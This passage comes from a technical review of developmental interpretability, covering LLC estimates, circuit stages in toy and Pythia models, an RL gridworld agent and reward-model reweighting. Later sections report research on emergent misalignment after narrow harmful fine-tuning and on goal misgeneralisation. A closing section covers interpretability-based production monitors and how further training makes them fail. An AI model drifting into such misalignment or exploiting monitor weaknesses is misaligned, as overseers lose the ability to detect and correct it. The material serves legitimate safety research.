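In the main result, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in its causal effect for 97 per cent of components, and new test strings gave nearly the same correlations. But the last column shows that a component's trace follows the effect of the typical component almost as well as it follows its own, so most of the agreement comes from a trend shared across the whole model. The trace also carries some information specific to its component, since pairing it with the effect of another component chosen at random gave a correlation of only 0.26.

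The cause of the shared trend matters for reading a refined LLC, because a head's curve can move as a result of learning elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint, and used them to divide each change in a component's trace among its possible sources. The component's own weights accounted for 21 per cent. Weights later in the network, which determine how its output is used, accounted for 44 per cent, and weights earlier in the network, which determine its input, for 35 per cent. The traces rose late in training because the components' inputs changed, even though changes in the components' own weights would have lowered them.

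The count is more specific to each component, but among the circuit's components, changes in the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in causal effect. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by growing stronger along directions that were already constrained, as in the second row of the earlier table. This is awkward for developmental interpretability because the count is the measure closest to what the LLC is supposed to be. It followed causal effects reasonably well in most of the model, but not in the one circuit whose role had been established.

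The gain measure did much better, but it is not independent evidence. Scaling a component's output down slightly is a mild version of ablating it, so the gain measure should agree with the ablation results. Once the team controlled for the gain measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with causal effect (0.07).

Measuring components one at a time also misses groups that perform the same function. At step 32,000, ablating all eight first-layer heads together lowered the preference for the right bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them singly added up to 0.08. Changes in the sum of the eight heads' traces correlated with changes in the sum of their single effects (0.71) but not with changes in the joint effect (0.03), so the geometry misses the shared function too. Ji and colleagues also measured how pairs of components interact, and found a weak association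 with the results of ablating both at once (about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs).

One finding favours ordinary SGLD. During training, a probe became better at reading the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The weak-setting SGLD estimates for individual components followed that improvement with a median correlation of 0.46, higher than for any measure confined to the limits. Between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow course of learning but could not show when any part of it happened.

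### From brackets to ordinary text

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by LLC estimate and by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings were similar on the bracket strings, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and it was −0.18 among attention heads alone.

The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the strings, and the team had identified the circuit on strings. The correlations also depended on how the team chose the random changes. They had scaled each change to the typical size of the weights it affected. When they used changes of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC does not depend on how anyone scales the weights, but an estimate made at a finite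 distance does. The fall from 0.64 on strings to 0.16 on natural text is therefore a good reason to distrust a single ranking, but it does not establish that geometry and causal effect diverge on ordinary text.

### What a change in the estimate shows about a mechanism

When an estimated LLC changes, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the model's loss has become more or less sensitive to changes in its weights at the scale the sampler explored, provided they have checked how far the samples moved and that the result holds under other settings. The change does not show that a circuit has formed, and a change in one head's refined LLC does not even show that the head itself has changed. Either conclusion requires ablations, and the estimate can at most suggest where to run them first.

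The results from Pythia-1B do not refute the stages found in small transformers, because they come from one model and one artificial task, which the model learned gradually and never fully. The team also compared the sizes of changes and did not look for plateaus, so the claim that a plateau marks the completion of a circuit remains untested in a model of this size.

An experiment with the two-layer language model could settle whether LLC estimates track the induction circuit. Researchers could reweight repeated phrases in training, as Wang and Murfet did, giving them no weight in several runs so that induction heads don't form and extra weight in several others so that they form early. They could then estimate the LLC curves with samples that preserve the models' predictions, and have someone who hasn't seen the curves use ablation to find when the circuit formed. Using divergence from each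 checkpoint's own predictions as the loss would keep the comparison fair, since models trained on different data are not near a minimum of the same training loss.

If the boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 mark the two halves of the induction circuit, they should come earlier in the runs with extra weight and disappear in the runs without induction heads. If they stay at the same steps in every run, they mark something else.

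## Whether later stages replace earlier mechanisms or build on them

Even if a stage boundary marks the completion of a circuit, it doesn't show whether the mechanism that previously did the same job disappeared or became part of the new circuit. The best evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and it differs from task to task.

### Heads that sort numbers

The clearest example of replacement comes from a transformer that sorts lists. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs. Each sequence contained ten different numbers from 0 to 50, a separator, and the same numbers in ascending order, which the model had to predict one at a time. To predict the next number, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies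 it to the output.

The model learned to sort within about a hundred steps, while the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. Both curves then flattened. During this period the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers into separate blocks, with each head copying only its own blocks, and the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals drew the boundaries between these stages by eye, using the curves and the heads' weights.

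On ordinary lists, where neighbouring numbers in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, development stopped there. On lists with an average gap of 2.2, one head's blocks kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. When the LLC reached its minimum, that head switched to copy-suppression, lowering the score of the number it attends to, and the other head now copied the whole range. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, because the predictions became less confident.

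This counts as replacement because a different head now copies the numbers in the lost blocks. The general procedure has not changed, so an early description of how the model sorts would still be correct, but an early map of which head handles which numbers would be wrong.

The outcome depended on the training lists. With ten numbers per list and an average gap of about 5, the model in effect switched one head off when the variance of the gaps was 6.8 or less. It developed copy-suppression at variances from 7.6 to 10.5 and kept the division into blocks from 10.8 upwards. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that easy data make the second head nearly superfluous, so weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, makes it too weak to dominate any block. But the average and variance of the gaps don't fully determine the outcome. Lists of 22 numbers with an average gap of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 produced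 blocks, while lists of ten with almost the same figures (2.4 and 2.7) produced copy-suppression.

The change also seems to go only one way. A model with blocks switched to copy-suppression after further training on closely spaced lists, but a model with copy-suppression did not switch to blocks after further training on ordinary lists. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this partly to copy-suppression's lower LLC, but that comparison is weak because the two LLC estimates came from different data and sampling settings.

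Accuracy on the training task would not have revealed the switch, but the loss on more widely spaced lists would have hinted at it, since it rose as the blocks shrank. The LLC curve also showed the change in this model, but not in others. When the researchers trained a model with three heads on ordinary lists, the third head switched to copy-suppression around step 5,859 with no sign of it in the LLC. An earlier post by the same pair, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, describes a model trained on answers in which they had swapped some neighbouring numbers. Its two heads settled into opposite roles after step 2,400 with no fall in the LLC.

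The LLC also fell around step 1,000 in a model with a single head, where no such division of labour is possible. A model that computed running totals reached its final structure without reorganising, while its LLC rose and levelled off.

### From a general rule to memorised tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a change in a model's whole solution. It used the in-context regression task of Hoogland and colleagues but drew the hidden rules for training from a fixed pool, so the model could memorise them.

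Two methods solve the task well. Ridge regression fits a rule to the examples by least squares, with a small penalty that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, without using the pool. The memorising method calculates the total squared error E of each rule in the pool on the examples. It then gives each rule the weight exp(−E/2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance (here 0.125), and predicts with the weighted average of the rules.

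Suppose each rule is a single number, the pool contains only 0 and 2, and the context has one example with x = 1. If the true rule and y are both 2, the memorising method estimates 2.00 and ridge regression estimates 1.78. If both are 0.5, which is not in the pool, the memorising method estimates 0.0007 and ridge regression estimates 0.44. Memorising is more accurate on the rules from training but can be far less accurate on new ones.

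Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, varying the number of rules in the training pool. Models trained on up to 128 rules ended close to the memorising method, and models trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128.

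They explain the detour by the trade-off between loss and LLC in the free energy formula. With very few rules, memorising has a lower loss and a lower LLC, so the formula never favours ridge regression. With a larger pool, memorising has a higher LLC and its advantage in loss is smaller. A Bayesian learner would then begin with ridge regression and switch to memorising when n / ln n exceeds the LLC difference divided by the loss difference.

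In an invented example, if memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 nats and raises the LLC by 20, the switch comes at about 19,800 examples. If a larger pool shrinks the loss reduction to 0.002 nats and raises the LLC increase to 40, the switch comes at about 248,000 examples.

The LLC estimates for the finished models partly fit this account. Among models that memorised, the LLC grew with the size of the pool and passed the value for ridge regression as the detour began to appear. Above 32 rules, however, it levelled off, although Carroll and colleagues had expected it to keep growing. They suspect that these models only approximated the memorising method. The formula also predicts that models should eventually memorise however large the pool is, but those trained on 362 or more rules never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues considered several possible causes, including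 limited capacity and too little training, but did not reach a conclusion.

They also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller pools, it spiked around the step at which the loss on new rules was lowest. For larger pools, the spike was weaker or missing, and the change happened close to the time of a general fall in the LLC that affected every model. This fall was perhaps the same collapse of weights that Hoogland and colleagues had seen in their regression model. Someone watching the LLC curve would therefore have caught the change in only some runs. A test on new rules would have caught it every time, but the loss on the training rules would not have shown that anything was getting worse.

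### Whether memorising replaces the general rule

Carroll and colleagues compared the models' outputs with those of the two methods but did not identify the parts of the network that carry out either one, so their results leave open whether one mechanism replaced another. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the memorising solution develops from the general one.

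Kernel regression predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. It learns no features and forms no circuits, so one circuit can't replace another. Yet in one study, its error on new rules also fell and then rose as the amount of training data grew.

Kernel models learn a function piece by piece, beginning with polynomial terms of low degree. On this task they first learn the average of the rules in the pool, then terms of degree three, which account for most of ridge regression. Degree three is enough because a simple way to estimate a rule is to multiply each example's x by its y and add up the results, and applying that estimate to a new x gives a sum of products of three inputs. Terms of higher degree come last and pull the prediction towards the nearest rule in the pool. On this view the general solution is roughly the memorising solution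 without its higher-degree terms, and a model that generalises has underfitted its training data.

The higher-degree terms depend on statistics of the pool beyond its mean and covariance. Turnbull and Simon removed such statistics from transformers' training data without changing the number of rules, and memorisation came much later. This is good evidence that the theory is relevant to transformers, but it does not show that a transformer keeps its early computation and adds to it. Testing this would require swapping parts of the network between checkpoints from before and after the change.

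### Heads that survive a change of strategy

Researchers have also run that test on another task where a general ability fades. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can appear and later disappear while the training loss keeps falling. Their data allowed a model to answer either from examples in the context or from labels stored in its weights. The fading occurred across a range of model sizes and datasets.

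In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the appearance and later loss of in-context learning in a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training.

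Early in training, the model found the matching character in the context and copied the label beside it. By the end, it chose whichever of the two labels had gone with the third character's class during training, wherever that label appeared. It did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Both strategies give the right answer on ordinary sequences, so the researchers told them apart by swapping the two labels, which makes the strategies give opposite answers. The two coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

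To find out which parts had changed, researchers put the second layer and the output step from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. These hybrid models behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoints, except during an initial flat stretch of training. When the researchers instead fixed the embedding and the first layer at one checkpoint's weights, behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

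The second-layer heads therefore keep their role, copying a label from the context to the output under both strategies. The first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, which changes which label the second layer copies. The first layer is still essential at the end of training, when removing its effect on the second layer's keys reduced accuracy on a test of the final strategy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. An early finding that the second-layer heads copy labels would still hold, but calling them induction heads would be misleading, because they no longer follow the pairing shown in the context.

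The shared heads also help explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers trained a model on a task that only in-context learning could solve, it got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. Second layers from a run in which in-context learning had never been useful also worked if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later. Parts of a mechanism can thus form before the whole does, as the early composition of induction heads in the two-layer language model also suggests.

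Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small mathematical model. If each of its vectors is reduced to a single number whose correct value is 1, the loss is

[(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α·a²d².

Here a is the first layer's contribution to in-context learning, d is its contribution to the final strategy, and b and c are the shared parts. Both μ and α are 0.1. The loss is 0.1 when a, b and c are 1 and d is 0. Changing a to 0 and d to 1 reduces it to zero. In the full version, d is a longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning comes first. As d grows, the last term drives a back to zero, while b and c don't change.

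If μ were zero, in-context learning would reach zero loss too, and there would be no reason for it to fade. To bring μ to zero in a real transformer, the researchers made the matching character in the context an exact copy of the third character, which makes the match easier to find. In-context learning then persisted, and it also did so in a 12-layer model with MLPs.

### Parsing deeper trees

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the best example of stages that build on one another. The study generated sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. A symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, and two more rounds of the same expansion produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has 8 symbols, and each symbol that expands has 2 rules that produce pairs and 16 that produce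 triples. The transformer predicts the last token of a sentence from all the others.

The inside-outside algorithm solves this task optimally in two passes. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out mistaken readings, and calculates a probability for every possible last token.

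Early in training, the transformer predicts from only the last two visible tokens, a and b. The missing token may complete a triple that starts with a, or it may complete a pair that starts with b, in which case a belongs to the previous unit. On average, two of the eight tokens fit each possibility, so a model that can't distinguish the two cases has to spread its probability over about four tokens. Parley calls this bigram-trigram confusion. With a correction for tokens that fit both cases, the predicted loss is ln 2 + ¾ ln 2, or about 1.21 nats. A model that identifies the ending as a triple can spread its probability over only two tokens, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

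The first correction is to look one unit further back. If the three tokens before *a* also form a grammatical triple, the sentence almost certainly ends in a triple too, since two triples in a row rarely occur by chance. The model's knowledge of triples remains useful, and the model has learned when to apply it. Parley measured the loss on sentences built entirely from triples, where the confusion harms predictions most.

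In the next two stages the transformer learns the second and then the third level of rules, and each level eliminates more wrong candidates. If N tokens were still possible before, the expected number afterwards is

1 + 7 × (16N − 1) / 511.

The 1 is the correct token, and the fraction is the chance that each of the seven others still fits. Starting from N = 2, this gives 1.42 and then 1.30 candidates, or losses of about 0.35 and 0.26 nats. The values are approximate because the starting figure assumes a large vocabulary. The transformer's loss curve has plateaus that correspond to these stages.

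Parley used linear probes at four checkpoints between steps 1,024 and 2,097,152 to look for three hidden symbols: the one above the second-last triple, the one above the third-last triple, and the one that covers the first nine tokens. Each became readable at the stage that requires it. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol covering nine tokens was fully readable only from around the middle layer onwards. Probes for the missing token then improved gradually over the second half of the network, as expected if an outside pass follows an inside pass. Early in training, those probes had reached their final loss after only a few layers.

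This makes a strong case that the information each stage needs is present, but Parley ran no ablations, so the probes do not show that the model uses it. Parley also trained new probes at every checkpoint, so they would have read a hidden symbol equally well even if its direction had changed between stages. Parley did not estimate the LLC, but the plateaus in the loss on triple-only sentences are enough to show that something changed.

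### From toy tasks to language models

The artificial tasks show that one mechanism can replace another while performance on the training task stays the same or improves. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models, because most of them could be solved completely in two ways and some repeated the same material a huge number of times. Carroll and colleagues trained each model on about 154 million sequences, so with a pool of 128 rules, each rule appeared about 1.2 million times. Most facts in ordinary text recur far less often.

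Small differences in the data also determined whether the early mechanism survived. In list sorting, survival depended on the spread of the gaps; in regression, on the number and distribution of the rules; and in the labelling task, on how exact the match was. The equivalent conditions for a large text collection would be hard to work out. Model size matters too. In the 12-layer model of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning on the original data faded so slowly that it was still present at the end of the run.

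GPT-2 also has copy-suppressing heads, but they are in later layers than the copying heads and reduce overconfidence, whereas those in the sorting model raised confidence. The similarity between the two trained models does not show that GPT-2's suppressing heads developed in the same way.

The closest parallel in a real language model is in Pythia, where many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn. If so, this would resemble the sharing of second-layer heads in the labelling task. Building hybrids from Pythia's published checkpoints would test this directly.

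The table sorts the cases by what happened to the earlier mechanism or concept. The re-encoding example comes from the work on feature directions in Pythia because none of the artificial-task studies compared directions across checkpoints.

| Case | What happened | Tests of behaviour | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | Gained, with no reorganisation | Accuracy rises | Rises, then levels off |
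| Grammar, deeper levels of rules | Gained, using what came before | Plateaus in the loss | Not estimated |
| Grammar, first correction | Refined | Loss falls | Not estimated |
| Feature directions in Pythia | Re-encoded | Can miss it completely | Unchanged by a pure rotation |
| List sorting, two heads, close numbers | Replaced | Only the loss on wider gaps | Minimum at the switch |
| List sorting, three heads | Replaced | Only the loss on closer numbers | Missed it |
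| Labelling characters | First layer replaced, second layer kept | Only with swapped labels | Not reported |
| Regression, 16 to 128 rules | Disputed: replaced or extended | Only on new rules | Spike in some runs |
| Function-vector heads in Pythia | Disputed: replaced or combined | Not established | Not reported |

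## Whether stages appear in larger models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Hoogland and colleagues found their stages in transformers with at most a few million weights, and most of the evidence on replaced mechanisms also comes from small models. The models behind chat assistants are thousands of times larger, and developers train them further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which do much to shape their goals and character. Few studies track the LLC in larger models or during this further training, so much of the evidence comes from other measures.

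### Dating an early change in Pythia

If a larger model passes through a real transition, independent measures should show it at about the same training step. Pythia is the obvious model family to check because many teams have used its checkpoints.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, followed the residual stream from layer to layer on 96 long documents. They described each document at each layer with two numbers. Let δ be the difference between the document's average activation and the average for the other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix of the activations within the document. Then

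distinguishability = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and dimension = (tr C)² / tr C²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Distinguishability is high when a single token's activations reveal which document it came from. The dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the document's tokens differ. If they vary equally in two directions, it is 2. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, it is 25/17, or about 1.5.

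In eight trained models from five architecture families, documents entered one small region of the plane formed by these two numbers and stayed there through the later layers. In most of the 156 networks with random weights, documents drifted away from this region. In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the points from the later layers were in the region at training step 256, but the great majority were at step 512. Over the same interval, the coefficient that measures how much each layer repeats the previous layer's movement fell from about 0.54 to nearly zero.

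The first of these signs is unreliable by itself, since 89 per cent of the points were already in the region at step 0, before any training. Song and colleagues classify step 0 as untrained because the layers were still repeating each other's movements. A third statistic, the rate at which the paths of different documents converge, rose without a jump. The change may have been gradual. Pythia's developers released no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so a steady change over those 256 steps, half of all training up to that point, would look the same as a sudden one.

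The table compares this jump with dates from other studies of Pythia. None of them comes from an LLC curve.

| Change | Source | Model size | Step | Checkpoint spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence between repeated phrases starts to change | Lee and colleagues | Several | About 128 | 64 steps before, 128 after |
| Jump in the geometry of the later layers | Song and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 256 to 512 | 256 steps |
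| Most lasting features start to form | Ge and colleagues | 160 million and 6.9 billion | About 1,000 | 488 steps before, 1,000 after |
| Many heads have high induction scores | Yin and Steinhardt | Several | About 1,000 | At best 488 steps before, 1,000 after |
| Most induction features appear | Ge and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 11,000 steps on average |

The spacing of checkpoints could explain the whole difference in timing between the jump and the start of feature formation. A feature first seen at step 1,000 may have begun to form just after step 512, and the jump may have come just before that step. The two events could therefore be anywhere from a few steps to 744 steps apart. The same uncertainty applies to the induction scores. The three dates are equally compatible with a single early transition and with two or three separate ones in quick succession. The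 models also differ in size, and each team chose its own threshold for when a change had begun.

Spacing cannot explain the different dates for induction. Heads scored highly at around step 1,000, but most induction features appeared at least 9,000 steps later. The two measures probably capture different things, since a head can attend to the right token well before the middle layer has a separate direction that fires only on repeated pairs, as Ge and colleagues required. The influence between repeated phrases began to change even earlier, perhaps because a model can learn that recent words are likely to recur before it has induction heads. A date for when induction forms therefore means little without the measure used to find it.

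Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, compared how well recent weight changes predict the next ones in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Their measurements start at step 7,000 and use checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so they cannot date the early jump. Later in training, the weights of attention heads and MLPs changed their behaviour at different times, and no single event in the loss curve accounted for these changes. This fits the wide spread of feature dates better than it fits a series of later stages shared by the whole model.

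### Stages in a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its actions instead of on correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the LLC to this setting by replacing the loss with the regret. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. The regret of weights w is

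G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the expected return and R_max is the highest possible one. The definition of the LLC is otherwise unchanged.

The agent's own policy produces its training data, which complicates the theory. Episodes collected under earlier weights over-represent whatever the earlier policy tended to do. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each episode's regret by the episode's probability under the weights they are assessing, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. If the old policy takes a path half the time and the new one takes it a quarter of the time, that path counts half as much.

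With this correction, they proved a version of the free energy formula in which n counts episodes and regret replaces loss, so it predicts the same kind of shift from simple to complex solutions. The proof requires that no episode's return exceeds the optimal return from its starting position. This holds if the environment has no randomness and the model can represent an optimal policy, but in a random environment a lucky outcome could violate it. How the result relates to gradient descent is unsettled, as it is for language models.

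They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks by 2 per cent with each step after the first. If the shortest path takes five steps, the best return is 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. A nine-step path earns 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, so its regret, the shortfall from the best return, is about 0.07. In 40 per cent of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random cell. The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, a type of layer designed for images. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the team could calculate the regret exactly.

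Training went through three phases, and the team estimated the LLC in 25 runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

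Elliott and colleagues set the stage boundaries by measuring the policy's distance from each of these three patterns, rather than by using plateaus in the LLC. At each transition, the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as the free energy formula would suggest.

This is the clearest match between the theory and a training run outside supervised learning, but it should be checked for a sampling artifact. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that an LLC curve can be little more than the loss curve upside down if the sampler moves the weights too far. An inverted regret curve would also rise at each transition, so the same problem could produce the rises seen here. However, the LLC also fell slowly during phase 3 in every run, while the regret hardly changed, so the estimates contain at least some information beyond the regret.

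Phase 2 is a small example of a safety problem called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. A mouse whose training stopped in this phase would perform perfectly whenever the cheese was in the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse gains no reward by leaving the phase. The sequence of phases also depends on the training settings. When the cheese was in a random cell in 70 per cent of episodes and the reward shrank by only 1 per cent per step, every run went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

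### Reorganisation behind a fixed policy

The slow fall of the LLC in phase 3 suggests that the network was changing internally while the mouse behaved the same. A follow-up by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), found, using refined LLCs, that the last two layers before the output accounted for most of the complexity in phase 1, when the policy ignores what the mouse sees. In phase 2, when the mouse first has to use its view of the grid, the convolutional layers accounted for most of it.

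The team then measured susceptibilities, which are how each part of the network responds when one starting position becomes more common in training. At the beginning of phase 3, the positions split into two groups. In one group, the mouse was below the cheese, to its right, or both, and the corner-seeking policy already worked well. The other group contained positions where that policy had failed. The team hypothesizes that the network kept a simple routine from phase 2 for the first group and added a more complex one for the second. Over the rest of phase 3, the two groups merged and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about fivefold, while the policy barely changed.

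If the hypothesis is right, an old mechanism survived a transition and then gradually disappeared, and no test of behaviour would have shown it. But two of the team's results weaken the idea that the split was inherited. They trained 101 agents with the cheese always in a random cell, which removes the corner-seeking phase, and 79 per cent of these agents still treated one or two directions differently from the rest. They also compared runs that had gone through phase 2 with runs that had skipped it, and found that the differences at the end of training depended mainly on how long a run had spent in phase 3. The split seems to be real, because the favoured directions were harder on average to change by altering the network's activations, but its origin is still unresolved.

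Another experiment gives better evidence, though only from a single toy environment, that susceptibilities measured in one phase can identify training data that matters for a later transition. During phase 1, two small sets of positions stood out in the susceptibilities. In one, the cheese was just to the right of the corner and the mouse was in the left column. In the other, the cheese was just below the corner and the mouse was in the top row. The team suspected that these positions helped the agent move from phase 2 to phase 3, so it removed them from training. Only 67 of 100 runs then reached phase 3, compared with 89 of 100 when it removed other positions as a control and 96 of 105 when it removed none.

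### A reward model with less bias towards length

Developers train many assistants with a reward model, which learns to score responses from human choices between pairs of them. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reduced this bias in a reward model built on Google's nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 by reweighting its training data according to susceptibilities.

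They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in easy comparisons, equally elaborate in normal ones, and less elaborate in hard ones. The original model chose correctly in only 42.4 per cent of the hard comparisons, worse than guessing.

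The team calculated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the losses on the three kinds of comparison. They then chose weights that should raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, and retrained the model. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

| Comparisons | Original accuracy (%) | After reweighting (%) | Change (points) |
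|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17. The model relied less on style but did not get better at judging answers overall. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 36 points for chat but by only 0.3 for code. A serious side effect was that, on questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, accuracy in the easy comparisons fell from 96 to 52 per cent. The team traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed the cause.

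The team used the same benchmark to choose the weights and to test the result, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which the team also consulted when choosing its settings. Reweighting by length alone did far worse, which suggests that the susceptibilities contained information beyond length.

This is the strongest evidence that tools from singular learning theory can be useful in a model of realistic size. It provides little evidence about stages, because all the susceptibilities came from one fully trained checkpoint and the team did not study when the bias formed during training.

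### An abrupt turn during fine-tuning

The best-known claim of a sudden change after pretraining concerns emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, it may start to give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the moment when this happens. They trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The simplest adapter consists of two vectors, so researchers can follow its direction from one training step to the next.

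In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a measure of whether a vector's path is bending. They take the vector five steps before and five steps after the current step, subtract the current vector from each, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two differences. If the vector moves from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), its path is straight and the cosine is −1. If it ends at (1, 1) instead, it has turned a right angle and the cosine is 0. If it returns to (0, 0), it has reversed completely and the cosine is +1.

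Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn, which *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes as a narrow window of training steps in which the adapter learns the direction for misalignment. The transition is visible in both the weights and the misalignment. The paper also reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked. Testing a model's answers at that peak could therefore miss a change already under way.

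Later studies make the link with behaviour less certain. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. With the two-vector adapter, the cosine spiked near step 200 of the first round, but in later rounds it rose and fell repeatedly without a spike. They found no correlation between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers, but this comparison is weak because the rates came from a larger adapter than the one that produced the spike.

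They also found that a difference in answer length had distorted the behavioural results. The examples of good advice were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 of them seemed enough to realign the model, after which further bad advice had little effect. When the team matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern in several models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose along a logarithmic curve as the training loss fell. This suggests that misalignment depends on how much of the narrow data a model has learned, rather than on a separate transition. Misalignment could still rise suddenly over time, since the loss sometimes dropped quickly. An abrupt turn in the adapter's weights is plausible, but the evidence is too mixed for developers to use it as a sign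 that behaviour has just changed.

### Dividing a whole training run

None of these studies uses the LLC to divide a frontier model's full training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, into stages. Ji and colleagues did not look for plateaus even in the much smaller Pythia-1B.

Changes in the training objective also make the LLC hard to track. The LLC is defined for a particular function of the weights, and developers change that function during training, from the loss on ordinary text to the loss on chosen responses and then to a reward. An LLC curve that changed functions at the same points could jump even if the weights stayed the same. Elliott and colleagues avoided this in the gridworld by using a single regret function to compare agents trained under different settings. They could do this because those settings share the same best policies. The loss on ordinary text can't be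 used in the same way for a chat model, because the model is not at a minimum of that loss after reinforcement learning.

Measuring divergence from a checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did, would avoid this problem. Researchers would also need closely spaced checkpoints around each change of training method. Rao and colleagues saved their adapters every five steps, while most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

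## When an interpretability finding should be repeated

Developers already rely on interpretability in models that people use. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools for reading a model's activations. Anthropic is interested in these tools partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their text reveals less. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. Researchers fit such a tool to one set of weights, and any further training changes those weights. How soon the tool fails depends on the kind of finding it is based on.

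### Circuits keep their algorithm and change their heads

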